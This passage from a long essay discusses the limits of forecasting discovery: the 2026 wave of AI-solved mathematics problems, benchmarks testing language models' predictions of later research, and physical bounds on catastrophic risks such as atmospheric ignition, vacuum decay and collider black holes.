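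They judged that mathematics had changed too much, and that there was too little data, for the model to support a firm conclusion. The number of new conjectures had grown by about 2 per cent a year, close to the growth of the world's population and presumably of the number of mathematicians, and this growth hides the true pattern of waiting times for proofs. Conjectures resolved within a few years or decades were probably missing from the list, since a problem usually has to stay unsolved for a long time to become famous.

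Hisano and Sornette's best guess was a 41 per cent chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. That is hard to reconcile with their rate of 1 per cent a year, which gives a problem still open in 2012 only about an 11 per cent chance of being solved in the next twelve years. The same rate gives 41 per cent over the 53 years from 1971, when the problem was first stated, so the estimate may have included years that had already passed. They say that they also allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, but they don't show the calculation. Nobody had solved the problem by 2024, which is compatible with either figure.

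### The break of 2026

For a while the simple model described the pace of mathematics quite well. If each of a hundred open problems has a 1 per cent chance of being solved each year, about one should be solved a year. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) used a different list, the 100 most-discussed open problems, and counted fewer than 32 solutions from 1992 to 2025, with no more than four in any year. Then, in about six months of 2026, AI systems and mathematicians working with them resolved 32.

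A forecaster could have used a Poisson model, the standard one for events that happen independently at a constant average rate. If the average number in some period is λ, the probability of exactly k events is

e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Even if the forecaster had generously assumed that every year would equal the record of four solutions, the expected number in six months would have been two, so λ is 2. The probability of 32 solutions is then e^(−2) × 2^32 / 32!, or about 2 × 10^(−27), and including the chance of more than 32 hardly changes it. Luck is not a plausible explanation for something so improbable. The model failed because the rate of solutions was no longer constant.

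The solutions were not independent either, since one system can work on thousands of problems at once. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63 per cent of these were full solutions and another 27 per cent settled special cases. Each took about three hours of ordinary computing on average and cost very roughly 100 to 1,000 dollars. Hisano and Sornette had treated the number of mathematicians as the driver of progress, but it was no longer the main limit.

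Specialists were as surprised as one would expect from the statistics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results "complete science fiction". Another mathematician, Roman Sauer, found one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems, where he had not foreseen that it would work.

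A sensible forecaster would not have believed the figure of 2 × 10^(−27), because it assumes that the model is certainly right. Suppose that, at the start of 2026, a forecaster had given a probability of 0.01 to new methods raising the pace to 32 in six months. If the pace did rise that much, the chance of seeing at least 32 would be about one half. The forecaster's overall probability of seeing at least 32 would then have been about 0.005, or one in 200, and almost all of it would have come from the possibility that the old trend would break. That probability is small, but large enough to justify some preparation.

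The model in the October release succeeded on about 9 per cent of the problems, which gives forecasters a new rate. But OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45 per cent, in work that used far more computing. Anyone extending the new trend has to decide which figure to start from.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Most people who watched AI closely did not see the break coming. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared eighteen months of AI progress with earlier forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

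| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem? | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| What will AI score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026? | 32 per cent (Todd, August 2025) | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| How much revenue will OpenAI and Anthropic have, at an annual rate, by the end of 2026? | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

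Not every forecast was too low. Todd's estimate of AI revenue may prove too high, and most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. The forecasts about mathematics were the least accurate. Todd had given a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve a problem of that difficulty by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers and its ability to have new ideas.

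He also explains his errors in forecasting the benchmarks. Progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last or the older one would return, so he often forecast something in between. He had also thought of scores as rising in a straight line. If a score goes from 2 to 4 per cent in a year, someone who extends that trend by equal additions will forecast 10 per cent three years later, while someone who extends it by repeated doubling will forecast 32 per cent. Language models that forecast research make errors about timing too.

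### Laws and trends

Popper explained such failures by distinguishing laws from trends. A law of nature holds universally, whereas a trend occurs in a particular stretch of history and lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. The historicist, he wrote, "cannot imagine a change in the conditions of change". Popper thought the central mistake of historicism was to believe in "absolute trends", which people extend into the future as if they depended on no conditions.

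Vaden Masrani used the distinction between laws and trends in his 2021 essay *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, replying to Max Daniel's comments on one of his earlier essays. Astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 because they rely on the law of gravitation. Someone who extends a trend has no such support. If a child grows one foot in the first year and two in the second, it does not follow that the child will eventually be fifty feet tall. "Trends stop", Masrani wrote, and he thought forecasts of superintelligent AI relied only on extending trends.

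Daniel had argued in those comments that climate policy also relies on forecasts of outcomes that new knowledge will affect. How much damage warming does by 2100 will depend on future discoveries in batteries, carbon capture, nuclear fusion and adaptation, yet nobody concludes that governments should ignore the climate. Daniel added that AI forecasters can make the same kind of conditional statements as climate scientists, such as what a given amount of computing power would cost if Moore's law continued.

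Masrani answered that climate science rests on laws, and part of it does. Physics supports the prediction that if the concentration of carbon dioxide rises by a certain amount, the planet will warm within a certain range. But physics cannot predict how much carbon dioxide people will emit in 2070, which depends partly on the price of solar modules, and forecasters estimate that price from a trend. Because a single forecast often combines laws and trends, it is more useful to ask which parts rest on which than to sort whole subjects into two kinds. Masrani still has a point against Daniel, because forecasts of AI rely much less on physics. A forecast can legitimately assume that Moore's law will continue, but people mostly want to know whether it will.

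Masrani objects to extending a trend arbitrarily far, but not to extending it a short way. Farmer and Lafond's model shows how soon the distance starts to matter. Their solar trend, extended to 2100, gives a middle forecast of about 0.014 cents per watt. A 400-watt panel would then cost less than six cents, which is surely less than the glass alone would cost. The model's 95 per cent range extends by a factor of about 1,500 in each direction, which fairly reflects the uncertainty, but even that range assumes that the same random process will continue for 87 years.

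The events of 2026 support Popper's distinction but count against Masrani's use of it. He ridiculed the idea that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was a step closer to superintelligence than its predecessor, and treated the weakness of trends as a reason not to worry. The trend in mathematics did end, but because progress became much faster. The possibility that a trend will break is a reason to widen forecast ranges in both directions, so it offers little comfort to anyone who fears a new technology.

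In his talk on Popper, Sandberg asked in what sense the study of macrohistory (the largest patterns of the past) and the distant future can be falsifiable. Cost forecasts are one way to make it so. Farmer and Lafond published a probability distribution for a specific quantity in specific years, and anyone can check how often outcomes fall within the ranges that such distributions give.

### Using a trend to anticipate a danger

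A trend is useful for judging a hazard when somebody has already identified a quantity to measure and the level at which it becomes dangerous. Suppose a machine that could help make a weapon costs a million dollars, and officials think that small criminal groups could afford one at 100,000. If the price falls by about 10 per cent a year, it will reach that level in about 23 years. If the size and correlation of the price shocks and the length of the record are like those for solar modules, Farmer and Lafond's method gives about a 20 per cent chance that the price will already be below 100,000 dollars after 15 years. Officials could reasonably start work on controls well before the expected date.

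This prediction is about timing, and it depends on knowledge that people already have. Somebody has to work out from what the machine does that it is dangerous and that 100,000 dollars is the price to watch, because neither fact is in the price record. The officials also cannot be sure that criminals will need the machine, since a new method might do the same job with cheaper equipment.

Hahn and Strassmann discovered nuclear fission without a particle accelerator, using neutrons from a small source of radium and beryllium on a laboratory bench. In 1935 a physicist could have noticed that accelerators were rapidly becoming more powerful and told a government roughly when they would reach a given energy. That forecast might well have been accurate, but it would not have predicted the discovery of fission.

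## Tests of language models on research results they had not seen

Researchers can use language models to test predictions about the content of discoveries on a large scale. Developers train a model on text written up to a certain date, its knowledge cutoff. Researchers can then ask it about results that scientists published later and compare its answers with the published findings. As with the cost records, they can choose the cases by a fixed rule and count every failure.

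Such a test can overstate a model's ability to predict if the model has already seen the answer, for instance in a draft posted online before its training cutoff. The result also depends on how much of the finished paper the question reveals. A model that picks from four listed approaches gets far more help than one that must predict a field's next finding without hints.

### Four questions about each advance

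*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called CUSP, built from 4,760 advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. The natural science advances came from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the AI advances came from widely read papers and from records on standard tests. The team split each abstract into a problem, an approach and results, removed newly coined names, and turned the pieces into 17,429 questions of four types.

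One of the advances, from December 2025, concerned drugs that act on the same receptor as morphine. A protein attached to this receptor binds and releases a small molecule called GTP, and some of the drugs favour the release. In mice, low doses of such a drug strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model with a cutoff in August 2025, answered all four types of question about this work:

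- **Will it happen?** GPT-5.4 thought that nobody would show this by December 2025, because the finding was so narrow. It said "yes" to an altered version of the claim, which was false.
- **Which approach will work?** From four options, it chose drugs that activate the receptor less efficiently. The correct option was drugs that favour the release of GTP.
- **How would you do it?** It proposed designing drugs with a statistical model of how the receptor changes over time.
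- **When?** It answered November 2029.

GPT-5.4 usually did much better than this at choosing the approach. The table gives each model's results on advances made after its own cutoff, so the models did not all answer the same questions.

| Model | Will it happen? (guessing: 50%) | Which approach? (guessing: 25%) | Own proposal (out of 10) | Average error in the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 5.0 | 9.5 months late |
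| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 4.0 | 12.6 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 4.2 | 15.7 months late |
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 53.0% | 3.3 | 35.9 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.6% | 46.6% | 3.9 | 25.6 months late |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3% | 43.4% | 3.5 | 4.9 months late |

The marks for proposals combine several qualities, including how specific a proposal is and how well it matches the approach the scientists actually took. GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 2.9 for specificity and 2.2 for the match, while GPT-5.4 scored 6.2 and 3.3. Newer models therefore wrote far more detailed proposals, but these were only slightly closer to what the scientists did.

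A program that always answered "no" would have scored 57 per cent on the yes-or-no questions. GPT-5.4 scored 49.1 per cent, but that figure already includes a correction for its tendency to prefer one answer, so 50 per cent is probably the fairer comparison. Either way, it could not tell the true claims from the altered ones. It also scored only about 50 per cent on advances from before its cutoff, some of which it had presumably read about, so its failure on these questions cannot be due simply to the future being unknown.

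Wu and colleagues gave human participants the same search results about 100 advances in AI that GPT-4o had received. The participants answered 73 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 52.5 per cent correctly. The participants took the test after the events, and although they were supposed to skip any advance they recognised, some may have half-remembered the outcome. If the comparison is even roughly fair, the evidence available beforehand supported better forecasts than GPT-4o made.

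The late dates are partly a result of how the team chose the advances. Suppose that one of ten similar advances will arrive in each of the next ten years, and nobody can tell which will come first. A sensible forecaster would date each one five and a half years ahead. Those forecasts would be four years too late on average for the two earliest arrivals, even though they show no bias across all ten. CUSP likewise contains only advances that had happened by March 2026, at most seven months after GPT-5.4's cutoff.

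The team also asked the models some questions before anyone knew the answers. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI systems operate a computer, was 79.6 per cent, and the models had to predict when a system would reach 83 per cent. A system reached it in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. This fits Todd's finding that most forecasters underestimated AI progress, but the first questions of this kind to be settled are those where the event happened early, which makes forecasters look too slow.

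### Questions that people have already posed

Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), written for the forecasting platform Metaculus, compares AI systems with professional forecasters on questions written before the outcomes were known, so no system could have read the answers. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. The result is good evidence that AI can predict whether and when an event will happen as well as skilled people can, once somebody has described the event.

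Models can also learn to predict which of two research ideas will work better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, described two methods to GPT-4.1, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety rules, and asked which had done better on a set of tests. They tested the model on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method appeared after its knowledge cutoff. It was right about 52 per cent of the time at first, and 77 per cent after training on 6,000 earlier pairs.

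On 45 pairs about language AI, their system was right 64.4 per cent of the time (29 pairs) and the majority vote of five experts 48.9 per cent (22 pairs). The sample is too small to be sure how large the advantage is. The system also scored 63.6 per cent on ideas whose results nobody had published, so it can't have been relying only on leaked answers.

A much smaller model can learn the task too. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters that scored 77.1 per cent, while GPT-5 scored 61.1 per cent without special training. A model had to answer correctly with the two ideas in both orders, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. Some of the small model's success may not be forecasting, because the test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas.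 On 705 pairs from outside language processing, with results from 2024 or later, the best version of the small model scored 49.1 per cent and GPT-5 scored 46.0.

Experience with similar experiments seems to matter more than general ability. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 AI experiment records. When models received lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting, the correlation between their ranking of new experiments and the actual ranking rose by 0.27. In tests with 13 models, adding these lessons could help more than switching to another model.

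Predictions like these are consistent with Popper's argument. Both methods have already been described when the model compares them, and Popper expected scientists to predict the results of tests.

### What the question gives away

CUSP's questions about the morphine study mention drugs that favour the release of GTP, listing them as option A. A pharmacologist in August 2025 who had never thought of separating release from binding could not have asked whether such drugs would work. Offering that option is like explaining the wheel to the Stone Age forecaster in MacIntyre's story and then asking whether anyone will make one.

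Suppose an exam in 1934 had asked physicists to choose among four explanations of Fermi's results with uranium, one of them being that the nucleus had broken into large fragments. A physicist who chose that option would have shown good judgement without needing to come up with the idea of fission. GPT-5.4's score of 79.2 per cent is evidence of the same kind of judgement. It does not refute Popper, because the people who wrote the questions already had the knowledge that the model was supposed to anticipate.

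A research question can help a model predict the answer even when its writers try to hide that answer. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took papers from AI conferences in 2025 and wrote a research question for each, leaving out the key ideas. They also picked up to five earlier papers that had probably inspired each paper. From these, a model wrote a research proposal, and another model scored it by how closely it matched any paper in a collection of papers published after the cutoff.

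| What the model (Qwen2.5-14B) received | Score |
|---|---|
| The earlier papers only | 51.3 |
| The question only | 62.6 |
| Both | 63.0 |

Once the model had the question, the earlier papers added almost nothing. The question may have helped partly by naming the topic. But the team wrote the question from the finished paper, which a real forecaster would not have had.

Some of these questions don't depend on hindsight. Long before 2025, people wanted a drug that relieves pain without slowing breathing, just as chemists wanted to make ammonia from nitrogen before anyone knew how. Test designers could isolate such questions by keeping only those that someone had published before the model's cutoff.

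### Rebuilding a paper from its sources

Other tests supply only earlier papers, without the question. In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models summaries of two papers and asked for the main idea of a later paper that combined the two. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 4.75 out of 10, usually identifying the right topic but missing the central contribution. Google's far larger Gemini 3 Pro did about as well. After training on the task, the small model scored 34 per cent higher than Gemini, so models can learn part of the skill.

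But another model had used the later paper to choose each pair of earlier papers. A forecaster with 1,000 recent papers could form 499,500 pairs and would have no way to tell which one was about to prove fruitful.

The scores are also easier to interpret when compared with what a model could score without any insight. In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models the papers that had most influenced a later AI paper and asked for its title and abstract. GPT-5 scored 5.64 out of 10, only 1.33 points more than the 4.31 it would have scored by submitting one of the supplied papers at random. A version that could search the earlier literature scored 5.86.

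Some individual scores were much higher. One target paper showed that a language model's internal activity contains a direction that indicates whether a question can be answered from a given text. GPT-5 with search proposed almost the same method and scored 9. One of the supplied papers had already reported a similar direction for true and false statements, so this discovery was close to what researchers already knew.

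*Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models a harder version of the test. For each of 643 papers from machine learning and five other fields, each model received the earlier works that the paper cited and proposed five ideas. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the paper's actual idea with 13.3 per cent of its proposals. The best single model in each field had at least one match among its five proposals for about 55 per cent of the papers.

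Chen and colleagues also had four models criticise and rank one another's ideas. The final proposals matched 36.0 per cent of the time, but the share of papers with at least one match rose only to 57 per cent. The process therefore mostly kept more matching proposals for papers that a single model could already match. The match rate was still 31.1 per cent for 236 papers that became public after the models' latest cutoff, so memory cannot explain most of the success. However, language models did all the judging, and nobody checked how often people would agree with them.

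Authors choose what to cite once they know what their paper says, so a reference list depends on the discovery. In 1985, a reading list that combined superconductivity with copper-oxide ceramics would have given a forecaster the most surprising part of Bednorz and Müller's discovery.

### Forecasts without such hints

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave a model the recent papers in one of 52 areas of machine learning, without a question or chosen references, and asked it for five ideas that researchers would pursue next. A second model searched for matches among papers from roughly the next four months. With the best method of summarising the earlier papers, GPT-4.1 had at least one match in 75.6 per cent of 624 rounds, and the small model Qwen2.5-14B in 95.4 per cent.

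Those figures are less impressive than they look because each round had on average more than 300 later papers that an idea could match. Li and colleagues therefore had a model rate how broad each idea was without seeing the later papers. Qwen's ideas were much broader than GPT-4.1's. Across all the rated ideas, the narrowest group matched about 21 per cent of the time and the broadest about 41 per cent, which is consistent with Rescher's trade-off between detail and security. It remains unclear how much of Qwen's lead comes from vagueness. In an earlier version of the study, human judges agreed with one another about matches only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

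Forecasting a whole field is harder still. Ajith and colleagues simulated a year of AI research starting in October 2024. GPT-5 wrote the papers, and each new paper became part of the literature for the next. The simulated papers were less varied than the real ones and increasingly resembled earlier simulated papers. The simulation also left out the experiments that real researchers learn from between papers.

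### The price of an idea in bits

In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) measure how much help a model needs to come up with a particular future idea, and use this to put a lower limit on the chance that it would do so unaided. Estimating that chance by sampling would take far too long if it were one in a trillion.

The method resembles the game of Twenty Questions. The model asks a multiple-choice question about the unknown paper and assigns a probability to each answer. A guide, which is another model that knows the paper, picks an answer and can communicate in no other way. An answer to which the model gave probability p costs

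−log₂(p) bits

Suppose the model asks about the field and gives computer vision a probability of 0.30. If the guide picks computer vision, the answer costs 1.74 bits. An answer with a probability of one half would cost exactly 1 bit. The questions continue until the model proposes an idea that a judge accepts as essentially the same as the paper's. If the total cost is K bits, the model could have reached the idea without help by choosing its own answers at random according to its stated probabilities, and

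chance of producing the idea unaided ≥ 2^(−K)

The team tested five models on 87 prominent AI papers from May to September 2026, after removing papers that any of the models could recall from the title. The median amount of help needed to produce a paper's idea was 69.9 bits for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 70.4 for Opus 5 and 71.6 for GPT-6 Astra. Fable's median is equivalent to the answers to about 70 evenly balanced yes-or-no questions. A model that needs 69.9 bits of help is guaranteed only about one chance in a billion trillion of producing the idea unaided. Choosing at random among these three models reduced the median to 55.8 bits, which makes the guaranteed chance about 18,000 times as high.

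The true chance may be much higher, because the model might reach the idea by other routes, and a better guide might find an easier one. A tiny chance of producing one particular idea is also weak evidence about whether a model can have good ideas, since even someone who writes excellent letters is very unlikely to write any given letter word for word.

On the 74 papers for which Opus 5 succeeded, it needed 72 bits of help on average. About 12 of those bits identified the field, and 44 supplied missing keywords. Sometimes none of the phrases the model offered was right, and it needed bits for the first two letters of the correct one. In the team's main example, the paper described a shared library of skills for AI agents. After 48 bits, the model Fable 5 had identified the library and a way of controlling its quality. It needed another 14 to reach the concept of a "skill ontology", a scheme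 that organises the skills and the relations between them.

MacIntyre would have expected the concept to require the most guidance. But "skill ontology" joins two familiar terms, so it was new only as a combination of known ideas, like a flying machine to Jules Verne's readers. A radically new concept might require far more guidance, or the method might fail altogether, because the model must be able to write out an answer before the guide can choose it.

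A model can produce the right idea without grounds for believing it, like the chemist who writes down an untested formula. Wen, Ma and Liang acknowledge that their test does not measure whether a model can identify which ideas are true. A rational forecast would require both producing the right idea and picking it out from thousands of wrong ones.

### A test closer to Popper's claim

A better test would collect forecasts before the discoveries are made. Li and colleagues recommend freezing the forecasts before the papers appear. In January 2027, for example, testers could ask a model for 100 statements about what researchers in some field will find within two years. Each statement would need a probability and enough detail to be checked. The testers would keep the statements secret, because a published idea might prompt a laboratory to try it.

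Vague forecasts could still match later results by chance. To check for this, the testers could mix the model's forecasts with decoys, such as equally detailed ideas for the same field that ignore its recent literature. Judges who don't know which are which would then compare them all with the results. If the decoys matched as often as the forecasts, the model would have shown no foresight.

The testers would also have to count what the model missed. Specialists who had not seen the forecasts could list the field's most important results from the two years, and the testers could count how many the model had anticipated. The testers could also check whether each result used a concept that already appeared in the literature of January 2027. CUSP cannot provide this kind of miss rate, because its questions describe the advances to the model.

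Suppose the model described a new mechanism in detail, gave that description a credence of 0.9 on good grounds, and turned out to be right. A Popperian could reply that the model had largely made the discovery in January 2027, much as AI systems now make discoveries in mathematics, and that the experiments only confirmed it. So no score on the test could refute the strict form of Popper's argument. A high score would still matter in practice, because it would show that much of what people were about to find could already be worked out from what they knew.

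A low score would show only how one model performed, and its successor might do better. If several generations of models kept improving on results that used existing concepts but made no progress on those that needed new ones, that would be stronger evidence for MacIntyre's view that new concepts are the real obstacle. It wouldn't prove that the obstacle is permanent.

Instead of waiting for new results, testers could train a model only on text from before 1938 and see whether it anticipated nuclear fission. They would have much less training text, and their knowledge of the answer could shape their questions. Asking what happens when neutrons hit uranium, for example, would already direct the model to the right experiment. To avoid this, they would have to ask what it expected from physics as a whole and count all the confident predictions that turned out wrong.

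## Calculations that limit what any future discovery could do

In 1935 nobody knew that a uranium nucleus could split, but any physicist could have calculated the most energy that a bomb might ever get out of a kilogram of material. Einstein had supplied the equation thirty years earlier:

energy released ≤ mass × (speed of light)²

According to E = mc², one kilogram of material can release at most about 9 × 10^16 joules, the energy of 21 million tons of TNT. A physicist could calculate this limit without knowing what the material would be or how anyone would set it off. Fission turned out to release the equivalent of about 18,000 tons of TNT per kilogram of uranium, and fusion a few times more, both far below the limit. If the equation is right, no future weapon will exceed the limit per kilogram either.

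Popper's argument does not apply to a physical bound like this one, because the bound covers every device, including devices that depend on ideas nobody has had yet.

Such a bound can hold even if the theory behind it is false. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that the most work an engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures between which it runs. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at 800 kelvin and gives off waste heat at 300 can turn at most 1 − 300/800, or 62.5 per cent, of the heat into work. Steam turbines, diesel engines and jet engines all came later, and none has exceeded Carnot's limit. Carnot wrongly thought that heat was a fluid, but later physicists derived the same limit from the theory that replaced his.

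The limit on a bomb's energy, however, covers only the energy in the bomb's own material. A bomb might also release energy stored in its surroundings.

### Energy gained and energy lost

The physicist Edward Teller raised this danger at a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If a bomb started such reactions in the surrounding air, and that air heated the next layer enough to react too, the reactions might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who would soon head the theory division at Los Alamos, judged this very unlikely. Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to take a train to see Arthur Compton, the leading expert on how hot gases lose energy as radiation.

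Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a classified Los Alamos report in 1946, a year after the first explosions. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain how it works:

1. Suppose that something has heated a region of air to a certain temperature.
2. Calculate how much energy the nitrogen reactions release there each second.
3. Calculate how much energy the region loses each second. The nuclei pass energy to electrons, and the electrons emit X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them.
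4. Divide the loss by the gain. If the result is above 1, the region cools and the fire goes out.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called this ratio the safety factor. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so wherever they were unsure they chose the more dangerous assumption. In one version, they let the nuclei react whenever they touched, ignoring the electrical repulsion that usually keeps them apart. They also assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, the energy produced when the two nuclei rearrange into magnesium and helium.

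The safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, but it fell as the air got hotter. The three men called this "disquieting", since the factor was only about 1.6 just beyond 10 million electronvolts, which is more than 100 billion degrees (quoted in Wiescher, *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*). Real bombs heat the air to a few million degrees, where nitrogen nuclei hardly ever get close enough to react.

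The calculation starts with air that is already hot, so it applies whatever heated the air. The 1946 comparison therefore covered hydrogen bombs, although nobody had a workable design for one until 1951. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller warned that much larger bombs might reach the temperatures where the margin was small. But they also calculated that a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres to heat enough air, and that a hot region of that size would also lose energy as its electrons collided with light.

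Later work widened the margin. In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the reaction, without being told why, and found it less likely than the 1946 calculation had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated what a planetary explosion would require. They found that even if the oceans held twenty times as much deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) as they do, igniting them would take an explosion of 20 million megatons, whereas the largest bomb ever tested released 50 megatons.

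The 1946 report nevertheless ended by recommending more research, because its argument was complicated, its experimental basis was poor, and there remained a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some less simple way. The report also left out a reaction, noted by Wiescher and Langanke, in which neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. By the 1960s, bomb tests had doubled the proportion of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere. This reaction could not set the air on fire, but it shows how narrow the report's result was. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had shown that bombs would not ignite the air, but had not tried to list everything else that bombs might do to it.

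Their result also did not give a probability. Compton reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the bomb project if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce such a figure. When he asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe thought the conditions for ignition could not plausibly arise, so he saw no basis for assigning a probability.

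### Experiments that nature has already run

Comparing rates requires knowing which processes occur, so the method is hard to apply to particle colliders, which physicists build partly to find unknown processes. But cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding with one another and with moons, planets and stars for billions of years. If a certain type of collision could cause a catastrophe, it should have done so somewhere already, whatever the mechanism.

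Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this argument in 1983 to assess the risk that a particle collision could destabilize empty space. Space may not be in its state of lowest energy, much as water can cool below its freezing point without turning to ice. A violent enough disturbance might then start a change to the lower state, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy every known form of matter. Hut and Rees estimated that some 100,000 collisions at energies about seven million times those of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's biggest accelerator, had already occurred in the region from which light has had time to reach the Earth. If any of these had started the change, it would have arrived by now. Hut recounts in *Vacuum Stability* that he then extended the argument to collisions between heavy nuclei, which are much more complex than single particles.

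Heavy nuclei became the issue in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) and members of the public feared a disaster. The laboratory commissioned a review. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, updated Hut and Rees's figures and found that about 10^47 comparable collisions between iron nuclei had taken place in the same region of space. They expected RHIC to produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years. The chance that one of those would destroy the vacuum is therefore at most about

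(2 × 10^11) / 10^47 = 2 × 10^−36

RHIC collides gold nuclei, which are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays. Since a collision takes two nuclei, natural gold collisions are 10^10 times rarer than iron collisions, and the limit rises to 2 × 10^−26.

The known properties of the Higgs boson now give physicists a more definite reason to suspect that the vacuum is not in its lowest energy state. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculated that a collision would have to bring together roughly a thousand Higgs bosons to start the decay to a lower state, and that high-energy collisions are extremely unlikely to do so.

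The argument from survival has a flaw, however. Even if disasters such as vacuum collapse were common, observers would exist only in places that had been spared, so all of them would find a perfect safety record. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom repaired the argument by using the age of the Earth. If disasters were frequent, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, before a disaster had time to strike, but the Earth formed rather late. From this they derived a limit of one in a trillion per year for the risk from colliders, which is much weaker than 10^−26 but takes into account that only survivors can observe their past.

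Jaffe and colleagues focused mainly on strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain many "strange" quarks as well as the two types of quark in ordinary nuclei. A strangelet could be dangerous only if strange matter were stable in bulk, if small lumps of it lasted long enough, if a collision could make one, and if it had a negative charge. It would then attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into strange matter, and in time it might convert the whole Earth. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely. They also noted that the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it, has survived about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei from space and iron nuclei on its surface.

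But a cosmic ray that strikes the Moon hits a nucleus at rest, so anything it creates flies off at high speed and may break up before it stops. In a collider, two nuclei meet head-on, and the product may be almost stationary. Arnon Dar and two colleagues therefore considered collisions between two cosmic rays in open space, where some strangelets would also be slow. These would eventually drift into newly forming stars and blow them up, but astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. This argument still fails if strangelets last long enough to do harm in a laboratory but decay before they reach a star.

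The limits therefore depend heavily on assumptions about objects that nobody has seen. According to Kent, the limits that Jaffe and colleagues derived from the Moon ranged from 2 × 10^−11 to 10^−5. He complained that their first version described even a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error. Their revised weakest limit, one in 100,000, is compatible with an expected loss of 60,000 lives (the probability multiplied by a world population of six billion). Kent argued that consistency with the rules for radiation hazards would require a risk no higher than about 10^−15 per year. He stressed that these figures are upper limits and that the real risk may be zero. Kent had noted in an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), that the flaws he found in the limits did not affect the theoretical arguments against dangerous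 strangelets. Jaffe and colleagues agreed, and came to base their case on those arguments.

The best argument of this type concerns black holes. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, the LHC could make microscopic ones, which should evaporate in about 10^−27 seconds. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) examines what would happen if they didn't. Cosmic rays would make such black holes too, but they would move so fast that, if they had no electric charge, they could pass straight through the Earth. One made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay. The Earth's survival is therefore weak evidence that those made at the LHC would be harmless, so Giddings and Mangano looked instead at white dwarfs, burnt-out stars dense enough to stop even the fast ones.

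How quickly a black hole would grow depends on the distance at which gravity stops feeling the extra dimensions and behaves normally. Giddings and Mangano split the possibilities in two:

| Distance at which gravity becomes normal | What follows |
|---|---|
| Below about 20 nanometres | A black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first. |
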